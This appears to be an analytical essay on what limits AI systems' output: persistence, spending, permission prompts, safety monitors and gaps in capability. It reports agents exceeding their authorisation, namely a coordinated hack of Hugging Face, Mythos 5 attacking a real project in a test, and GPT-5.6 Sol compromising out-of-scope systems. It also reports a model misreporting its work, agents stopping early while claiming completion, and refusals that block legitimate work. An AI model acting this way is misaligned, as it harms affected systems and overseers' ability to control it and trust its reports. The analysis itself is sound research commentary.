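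The 9% is only a rough success rate. It counts partial progress, so it overstates the rate of complete solutions. But it may also leave out lesser problems that the model solved, because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. The rate also depends on how hard the 4,000 problems were.

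The October results are good evidence that a person doesn't have to send the model new messages every few hours. They don't show that encouragement has become unnecessary, because OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, and a single prompt can contain as much urging as the one for the cycle double cover conjecture did. Sutherland also thinks people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

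Some problems still needed far more computing. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) contrasts the October results with OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That solution took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. So some of the roughly 3,600 problems without a published result may need only a larger budget. Running the same model on a random sample of them for 30 hours instead of three would help estimate how many.

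*FrontierMath Erdős* almost entirely rules out early stopping as an explanation. Bloom, who runs a website of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, aiming for the most interesting and difficult. Each agent had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It kept working until it succeeded or reached a limit of $300 or 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models settled none.

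These agents couldn't give up by declaring the problem too hard, so the low scores must have other causes. Their $300 budget was far smaller than the $100,000 for the AES attack. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if it first has to rebuild standard results that the Lean library lacks. And the list contained only conjectures that earlier AI systems had left open. Better tools might not help much, since on a different set of open conjectures, giving agents a large library of papers and the ability to delegate to other agents made no difference to accuracy.

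The problems AI has solved vary in difficulty. The mathematician Noga Alon was surprised that the cycle double cover proof was short, and Scientific American reports that it required few new ideas. Bloom describes many of the Erdős problems that AI solved as obscure, with solutions that were straightforward modifications of known techniques. Patience is particularly useful for finding such proofs, since the methods already exist and someone only has to try enough combinations. But Bloom makes an exception for a few famous problems that AI solved, including the unit distance conjecture, on which mathematicians had worked hard and published many papers.

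### Does more spending keep paying?

If early stopping were the main problem, an agent that had to keep working should keep making progress. METR (2026) tested this by measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person only on smaller budgets.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their improvements, which together saved 9.8%, had taken about 24 hours each. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other improvements and estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

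Six agent runs then started from a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. METR's software prompted the agents to continue until they had used many tokens, because agents often say they have finished without trying very hard. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were $0. The others had horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 finished with a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 with about 1.5%. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

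The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, so the $3,300 figure is very uncertain. The comparison also counts the agents' computing costs but not the people's, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' spending. But cheaper experiments wouldn't raise the horizon much. If an agent never gets beyond 1.5%, a person can match its best result for about $3,750 at METR's central estimate, no matter how little the agent spent.

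The agents worked long and hard after METR's software pushed them, but mostly on small adjustments. METR found them generally not very ambitious. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings, and the contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". Human contributors more often changed the design of the model or the system that trained it. The maintainer would still have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, and called one of GPT-5.5's the coolest of the batch.

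This pattern would explain why running an agent twice doesn't give twice the improvement. METR compares it to picking apples. If an agent can reach only the low branches, it picks those apples quickly and with little effort, and more time under the same tree brings few more. Cunningham (2026) argues more generally in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. If so, a larger budget helps only until the agent runs out of things it can do.

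The ceiling has probably risen since then. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments for AI research, using the same coding agent to carry out the experiments for models and people. They recruited 24 human experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. To reach the same score, the expert standard needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about 30 times as much.

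But the same study found that models' final scores have improved much more slowly than their speed. Since December 2025, the speed at which the best models match the experts has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models therefore seem to make the easy gains much faster, but get only slightly further each month on what is harder. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check, which suits models well.

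### Experiments that vary only the encouragement

Psychologists can test encouragement by giving everyone the same task and changing only the wording. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, did this with five models on tasks such as programming, summarising and creative writing. They put one of ten short messages, or none, before the task. One message promised a $1,000 reward, and another warned that the task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard.

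Discouragement reliably made the models give shorter and worse answers. Encouragement improved answers for some combinations of model and message but not for others. This would make sense if models already work close to their usual best on ordinary requests. A famous open problem may itself discourage a model trained on accounts of decades of failed attempts, and a few firm messages might then only restore normal effort.

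The experiment can't confirm that AI models fail at hard problems because they don't try. Its models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old and couldn't have solved a major open problem however hard they tried. None of the tasks took days. Another language model graded the answers, partly for apparent effort, so a longer answer could have scored better without being more correct.

A debugging study seems closer to the AES case but is weaker evidence. In *Trust Over Fear*, WUJI (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 nine debugging scenarios from a real program, with five runs under each of three conditions. Compared with no special prompt, a prompt that expressed trust in the agent led it to find 25% more problems that the task hadn't mentioned. Threats of replacement led it to find 10% more, a difference that was not statistically significant.

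However, the trusting prompt also contained a five-step debugging method, which could account for the whole difference. WUJI developed the prompt and, in an earlier comparison, also decided what counted as a hidden problem. That comparison's figures are inconsistent, with 33 total problems reported for the trusting prompt but 51 hidden ones.

A convincing experiment would test a current model on hard research problems and vary the wording and the budget separately. Some runs would include encouragement and others a neutral text of the same length, with the same tools and number of agents. Half of each group would be free to stop, and the other half would have to use a fixed number of tokens. If neutral runs did as well as encouraged ones when neither could stop early, encouragement would help only by prolonging the work, and a minimum running time could replace it. If encouraged runs still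 did better, the wording would be changing what the model tries. If nothing helped, the failures would come from a limit of the model or from too small a budget. The problems should include some false conjectures, to show whether encouragement also leads to more bogus proofs.

Such an experiment would need many problems. Suppose neutral runs succeed 9% of the time, as in OpenAI's October evaluation, and encouragement doubles that rate. Each of the two groups would then need about 225 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $300 per attempt, the comparison would cost about $135,000, only a little more than the AES attack alone cost. At $100,000 per attempt, it would cost $45 million, and the case for encouragement depends mostly on problems of that size.

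## How much do permissions and safety restrictions hold AI systems back?

Persistence helps a model only if the product allows it to keep working. Companies decide which tools a model can use, when it has to ask before acting, which requests it refuses and who can use it. The best available figure is that users who turn off a coding agent's approval prompts produce about 25% more code changes, and even that may be too high. The effect of refusals and other safety checks is much harder to estimate, because companies rarely publish how much legitimate work these measures block.

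### What the restrictions cost users

Most people use AI through a chat, where the model answers one message at a time. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that most of the world still thinks of AI as "chatbots and better search". People who think of AI this way are unlikely to give a model a task that would take it hours.

A better interface only partly solves this, because how much a model does per message also depends on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. A typical prompt led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when they seemed to be an expert, a difference of 140%. Much of that difference came from experts doing different work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the model,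 each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% more actions, or about 41% in total.

Approval prompts have a more obvious drawback. Claude Code used to ask before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Modalità automatica per Claude Code* calls these defaults "purposefully conservative" and acknowledges that they prevent people from starting a large task and walking away.

Limits on running time and memory also hold back long projects. An agent that has to stop after an hour can't finish a job that needs five, and one that keeps nothing between sessions needs the user to explain the project again each time. Safety monitoring can also cut work short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the monitoring of GPT-6 Astra may wrongly pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue,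 but a task that another company's software sends to the model stops.

OpenAI's models now refuse more of the requests it forbids. In its tests of attempts to get prohibited help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk are also refused a broader range of requests. The company expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for people who defend computer systems. It gave no figure for how often they stop legitimate work, and the refusal rate for forbidden requests doesn't help to estimate that.

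Some products pass a sensitive request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Users who don't notice the switch may blame the stronger model for the weaker one's errors, and so mistake a restriction for a hard limit on what the stronger model can do.

Companies also withhold whole models. Claude Mythos 5 is available by invitation only, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. Governments can restrict access too. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for part of the month.

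OpenAI's delays have been fairly short so far. On 7 August the company said it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Selected organisations got the model on 3 September, and paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In late September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and seven weeks later it published the safety report for that model's successor, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

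If time horizons double every three to four months, they grow by about 33% to 46% in seven weeks. That matters to users who would have benefited from the better model, but it can't explain a severalfold gap between what AI can do and what people get from it.

Delays in training could slow progress more, because they affect later models too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that stricter requirements slow releases. But much of the computing power can go to other work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's computing for Astra-class models fell by about 59% in one week in August, and that a 17% increase for other models offset most of the decline.

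### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the main evidence that models could work more independently than they do. It covers Claude Code sessions and nearly a million actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. To protect users' privacy, Claude classified the data, and staff could not inspect it by hand.

The longest 0.1% of turns, or stretches of uninterrupted work, grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. Anthropic inferred a deployment overhang mainly from this smooth growth. Users may gradually have learned to trust the agent with work it could already do. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the change was confined to the most ambitious sessions.

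But steady improvement in the models could produce a similar curve. Growth from 25 to 45 minutes in three months means doubling about every three and a half months, roughly as fast as METR's time horizons have doubled since 2024. Perhaps users were only keeping pace with better models, starting from a low level. Anthropic measures how long the model runs, while METR measures how long the work would take a human. Comparing growth rates avoids that mismatch, but not the difference between real use and METR's idealised tests. Three months of data is also too little to tell these explanations apart.

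Users' habits are more direct evidence of growing trust. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Some of the trend may be selection, though, since people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

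Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic counts this as further evidence of an overhang, but it is weaker evidence than the smooth growth because the company released new models during those months, including Claude Opus 4.5. A better model would need fewer corrections and succeed more often even if users' trust hadn't changed. Still, results did not get worse as interventions fell.

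Claude also limits itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Missing passwords or access accounted for 12%, and requests for approval for 11%. Wider permissions might remove about a quarter of these stops, but most of the others happened because Claude needed a decision or information.

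On the other hand, most oversight covers actions that someone could undo. About 80% of the actions by customers' agents came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved, though that figure is probably an overestimate. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Some reversible actions need checking too, because they can do harm before anyone undoes them. But asking for permission before every action is a poor way to find the dangerous ones.

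Anthropic earns more when customers use Claude Code more, so it has an interest in concluding that customers should trust Claude Code with longer tasks. The company lists the study's weaknesses at length, but the sessions are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

### Replacing approval prompts with an automatic check

Anthropic acted on this view in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most paid plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works. Claude can read files and edit those in the project freely. A separate model checks riskier actions and blocks any that seem dangerous and the user hasn't authorised. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

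Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared the automatic check with human reviewers. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

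People rejected only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the check alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files would probably do better. Still, the decline over a session suggests that constant prompts make people less careful.

The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. It missed 17% of 52 cases where Claude went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which usually requires only a retry. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

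Results from real use also favour auto mode, but less convincingly. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions the system flagged. If it flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall.

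Users of auto mode on team and enterprise plans produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. They had chosen to turn it on, so they may have been more productive anyway, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. The figure could also understate the benefit if auto mode lets people attempt larger projects, because a count of pull requests doesn't measure project size. Still, the increase would have to be far larger than 25% for cautious design to explain most of the gap in software work.

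The effect may have been modest partly because many users were already avoiding the permission prompts. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved certain commands in advance. An agent can therefore be less restricted in practice than it would be under the official defaults.

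People approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most requests were probably harmless, so approving 97% of them isn't necessarily careless. But a person who reads a plan can catch a misunderstanding before the agent spends hours on it, and is more likely to know whether the plan is right than whether the 60th command is safe. Reviewing plans also fits how people already divide the work. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

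### Why companies became more careful

Events in 2026 gave companies good reasons for caution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

In the same month, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The attack failed, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

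In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

The two July incidents are strong evidence that capable agents need some restrictions, but they don't show that ordinary products have too few. In both cases, the usual safeguards were off. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that the public had no access to the versions that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later tested its safeguards and believes those in its products at the time would have prevented the break-in. UK AISI also said its test conditions didn't reflect commercial use.

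The incidents also show that models from the same period can need very different amounts of caution. When Anthropic replayed the UK AISI test from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. A rule strict enough for Mythos 5 might be stricter than some of the others need.

OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra but chose not to because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits. This makes it the clearest case of a restriction that was both a design choice and a consequence of a defect. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models on laziness. Training a model to keep going may therefore fix the early stopping that frustrates researchers, but also make the model more likely to continue when it should stop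 and ask.

Supervision can also be justified when an AI system poses no danger but isn't competent enough to work alone. Help Net Security reports that when agents at OpenAI succeeded at research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those successes involved at least one intervention. Some of those tasks would presumably have failed without it.

Companies still disagree about how much caution the same kind of evidence requires. In August, OpenAI paused some work on its models, days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both decisions could have been right, since the companies had different models and safeguards, but the choice depends partly on a company's judgment.

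Holding back a dangerous model also keeps businesses from using it. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Mythos is both a potential weapon and the next major advance in business software, and that companies across the economy need such models to become more productive. Ball opposes both government control of the AI companies and leaving them entirely alone.

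### How to tell needless caution from necessary caution

Whether an approval prompt is worth having depends on how often the agent does something harmful, how often the reviewer notices, how much damage the action would do, and what the review costs. If q is the share of actions that are harmful, r the share of those that the reviewer catches, D the damage each would do and c the cost of one review, the prompt is worthwhile when:

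q × r × D > c

Suppose one action in 10,000 would do $10,000 of damage, and each review takes five seconds of a person's time, which costs about 8 cents at $60 an hour. The catch rates in the table come from Anthropic's experiment, and the other numbers are invented.

| Situation | Share of harmful actions a person catches | Damage prevented per review |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all the testers | 13.6% | 14 cents |
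| After 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 5 cents |
| In addition to the automatic check | 0.6% | 0.6 cents |

The review is worth its cost on average, but not late in a session or when the automatic check is already running. With the check running, the possible damage would have to reach about $150,000 to justify spending 8 cents on the extra review. So a prompt that wastes time when an agent edits a test file can be a sensible precaution when the agent can delete a company's database. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

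The best evidence would be error rates before and after a company widens permissions. Anthropic is unusually well placed to measure them because it made auto mode the default for individual and team plans on 14 August but initially left it optional for enterprise customers. Comparing the change in serious harm between the two groups would help separate the effect of auto mode from that of new models. The comparison should count harm per completed task as well as per session, since agents with more freedom also attempt more.

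If output rose and harm per task stayed the same, the old prompts were unnecessary. If harm per task also rose, the prompts had been preventing some harm, and the change was worthwhile only if the extra output justified the extra harm. If harm per task fell, as Anthropic's own tests suggest it would, the prompts were mainly a poor safeguard. The company would then have given users more freedom by improving its safeguards, with less of a trade-off between freedom and safety than either side of the dispute tends to assume.

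If serious harm occurred in one session in 10,000, such a study would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. Anthropic has already analysed that many sessions for other purposes. Companies would also need to publish how often refusals and safety monitors stop legitimate requests, as Anthropic did with its 0.4% figure.

Better behaviour in a new model can make an old restriction unnecessary. In one OpenAI test with safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise systems outside its task in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI still gave Astra stronger safeguards. This makes sense because a model that is better at hacking can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. A lower chance of misbehaviour (q) doesn't justify looser rules if the potential damage (D) has grown by more.

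Even good results from ordinary use would be weak evidence about the risk of the most severe harms. If 500,000 sessions passed without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170,000. That might be acceptable for an agent that edits spreadsheets, where even a bad mistake affects one company, but it would not be for a model that can break into well-protected systems and has millions of users. Limits on who can use such models will therefore probably last longer than approval prompts.

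## Which limits would remain if developers were bolder?

Wider permissions wouldn't give models abilities they lack or companies more chips. Critics of language models have often been wrong about which tasks the models can't do, but one of their broader complaints, that models stop learning once training ends, still largely holds. Shortages of money, chips and electricity are easier to measure than gaps in ability. The recent growth in computing power depends on spending that more than doubles every year, and spending can't keep growing that fast until 2030 unless AI makes the economy much larger.

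### What language models may lack

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize for AI systems that handle unfamiliar puzzles, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and practice. A person who plays decent chess after one afternoon has learned far more from each game than a program that masters chess after millions of games. On this view, language models look intelligent mainly because their training data covers so much that they rarely meet anything new.

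Chollet also blames the industry for overindulging in language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quotes him as saying that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". If he is right, some of today's hard limits exist because companies lacked the ambition years ago to fund a wider range of research. The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had. He made it in 2024, before reasoning models appeared, and the approach he criticised has improved a great deal since.

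Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks text is too poor a source for learning how the physical world works. He often compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, for a total of about 115 trillion bytes. The text used to train a large model amounts to about as much data, but the child has seen the physical world and can do things like clear a table. LeCun would rather train systems to predict an abstract description of what happens next in a scene than to predict the next word.

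He has also argued that a system that writes one word at a time must eventually go wrong, because each word carries some risk of an error it can't take back. That argument now looks weak, since reasoning models do go back and fix mistakes. The point about the physical world is harder to dismiss. The economist Robin Hanson says in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that attempts to train AI for physical work with physics simulations have brought only limited gains so far. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, thinks robotics looks solvable with the current type of AI. Neither offers a measurement that would settle the question.

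Gary Marcus makes the broadest case that limits would remain. According to R&D World, he told an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025 that language models are "deeply flawed imitators" that often fail on kinds of things they weren't trained on, a problem he says he wrote about in 1998. He wants hybrid systems with specialised parts, and his favourite example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures and does nothing else. He also cited silly mistakes, such as a picture with five hands when the user asked for three.

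Individual mistakes are weak evidence of a permanent limit because the next model may not make them. The claim about unfamiliar tasks is more serious, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, concedes part of it. He told an interviewer that current models are "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks but still struggling with some basic ones. He and Marcus disagree about whether making one kind of model bigger and training it better will fix these weaknesses.

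### What the ARC-AGI tests show

Chollet's own benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, is the best available test of his argument. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models did badly for five years, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, which the ARC Prize later estimated had cost about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 per puzzle.

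ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same type as the first version. Ordinary people could still solve them, but o3 scored only about 3%. By February 2026, less than a year after the release, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%, at about $14 per puzzle.

The third version, from March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games without instructions. A player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can finish all of the games, while the leading models in March scored below 1%. Much stronger models have come out since, so that result is a poor guide to how well models perform in December.

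The scoring also makes the gap look wider than a count of finished levels would, because it squares the ratio of the actions a person needed to the actions the model needed. A model that completes a level with ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%. This is harsh, but it follows from Chollet's definition, since someone who needs ten times as much practice has learned less efficiently.

These results refute the idea that nothing built on a language model could solve such puzzles. Chollet could fairly reply that o3 was a different kind of system, because it explored many lines of reasoning before it answered, and that he had always said some kind of search was necessary. But he would still be conceding most of the practical point, which is that companies got past the limit by adding to language models rather than replacing them.

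The fall in cost from $4,500 to $12 means that models use computing more efficiently, but it is weak evidence of how efficiently they learn, because companies can train them on large numbers of similar puzzles before the test. A system that learned new skills as people do would score well on the day a new version came out. So far, language models have started near zero on every version. Their scores then stayed low for five years on the first version and rose within a year on the second, which suggests that the gains came from better models and extra training, not from brief experience with the puzzles. First-day scores on the next version will be better evidence of how efficiently models learn than any later scores on this one.

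### Learning that lasts

Language models lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep improving with experience, as a person does over a month in a new job. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, normally stay fixed after training. It can learn a lot from documents and corrections within a session, but it loses that knowledge when the session ends unless something has saved it.

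Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he agrees that models' lack of basic learning abilities makes them less productive. His example is GPT-6, which "can solve Millennium Prize problems" but can't do the work of his video editor. Mathematics problems come with everything needed to solve them, whereas a video editor's job depends on hundreds of small preferences that nobody has written down.

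The usual substitute is to let an agent keep notes and read them at the start of each session. This works for facts, such as a client's dislike of jump cuts, but much less well for skill, which is hard to put into words. The agent also has to recognise which notes matter.

A more direct approach is to update the weights, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write notes on it, train on those notes, and then answer questions without seeing the passage again. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47% after it had learned through reinforcement which notes helped most. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the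 earlier ones.

The result shows that a model can usefully train itself on new facts, at least for a while and on a small scale. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* treats this kind of work as an early sign to watch, especially if it moves beyond demonstrations. Some experts AISI interviewed thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning.

Caution may partly explain the delay in releasing models that keep learning after release. If a model's weights changed with every customer, the safety tests a company ran before release would no longer apply to the model in use. A bolder company could accept that risk, but it would first have to keep the model from forgetting what it already knows as it learns new things, so caution can't be the whole explanation.

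### The UK AI Security Institute's list, a year later

AISI based its list on expert interviews, a literature review and an internal workshop. It mostly interviewed experts who think scaling up language models will be enough for AGI, so architectural objections like LeCun's probably got less attention than they would in a survey of the whole field. The full report lists eight limitations, which AISI's summary groups under six headings.

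| Limitation in September 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Remains. Models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Overtaken for software tasks with clear goals |
| Complex environments | Partly overtaken in simulations, where capable models now usually run a vending machine at a profit |
| Reliability | Better, but still a limit for work that nobody checks |
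| Adaptability | Remains |
| Original insight | Overtaken in mathematics |

AISI wrote that people kept an advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, and that the length of task models could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, models would complete month-long software tasks by 2030. METR's estimate of 12 hours in February 2026 is fewer than four doublings short of a working month (160 hours). At the more recent pace of three to four months per doubling, models would reach that length in the first half of 2027. Both dates depend on the trend continuing and refer to a 50% success rate.

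The item on original insight went out of date fastest. Most of the experts agreed that models' failure to produce original ideas of scientific value was a major shortcoming, but within a year AI had settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. This is a reason to be cautious about expert lists in general. It is less clear that AI has made similar progress in fields where nobody can check an idea quickly, so lack of original insight and weakness on hard-to-verify tasks may have been largely the same limit.

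### Why each improvement costs more

Heitmann and colleagues attribute much of the past progress on these limitations to more computing power, and expect that to continue. How much improvement does more computing buy? In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a model's loss fell smoothly as they used more compute, the total amount of calculation in training:

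loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model assigned probability p to the word that came next, the loss for that word is −ln(p), and the overall loss is the average across words. Halving the overall loss requires 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰, times as much compute, slightly more than a million times.

| Increase in compute | Loss that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% |
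| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1 million times | 50% |

If compute triples every year, a millionfold increase takes about 12 and a half years. Even that may be optimistic. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that companies had been training models on too little text for their size, and that a better formula for predicting loss includes a minimum no model can beat. The minimum exists because a writer could have continued a sentence in several ways, so text is partly unpredictable. A model near the minimum can't halve its loss, however much compute is added.

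But a fall in loss doesn't show how much more useful a model has become. Suppose that in a text of 1,000 words, one word is the answer to a hard calculation, and a better model raises its probability of getting that word right from 10% to 90%. The loss for that word falls by about 2.2, so the average loss per word falls by only 0.0022. If the average was 2, that is a drop of about 0.1%, even though the model is now far better at predicting the only word the user cares about. A small fall in loss can also come entirely from better guesses about punctuation.

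Usefulness can therefore rise quickly while loss falls slowly, particularly on long tasks, where small gains at each step compound. Reinforcement learning or better tools can also make models more useful without more pretraining. The scaling law is good evidence that one measure of quality takes steadily more compute to improve, but it can't show that models will stop getting more useful.

Scaling laws are only observations, as Marcus says, and he points out that Moore's law, a similar pattern in computer chips, eventually stopped holding. Returns diminish predictably as long as a scaling law holds. If it fails, they could diminish faster, or something better could replace it. Marcus cites Llama 4 and GPT-5, but the fact that they were disappointing products doesn't show which of these has happened.

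### Text, chips, electricity and money

Bolder developers would still face a limited supply of text. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had written the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that companies would use it all up between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Doubling that amount three times would take nearly all of the estimated supply.

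Companies can make more training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works well where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a model can write many mathematics problems, and the company keeps those whose answers pass a check. A model can also practise billions of times in a simulated environment, as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours. Neither method helps much with a task whose outcome nobody can simulate or score. Learning more from each example will probably take new methods, according to the article.

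Patel replies that better data comes from ordinary AI research. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better architectures did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. If so, AI systems that do research could do it too. However, public datasets may differ from the ones leading companies use, and a filter can only select knowledge that someone has already written down, so it can't supply the video editor's unwritten preferences.

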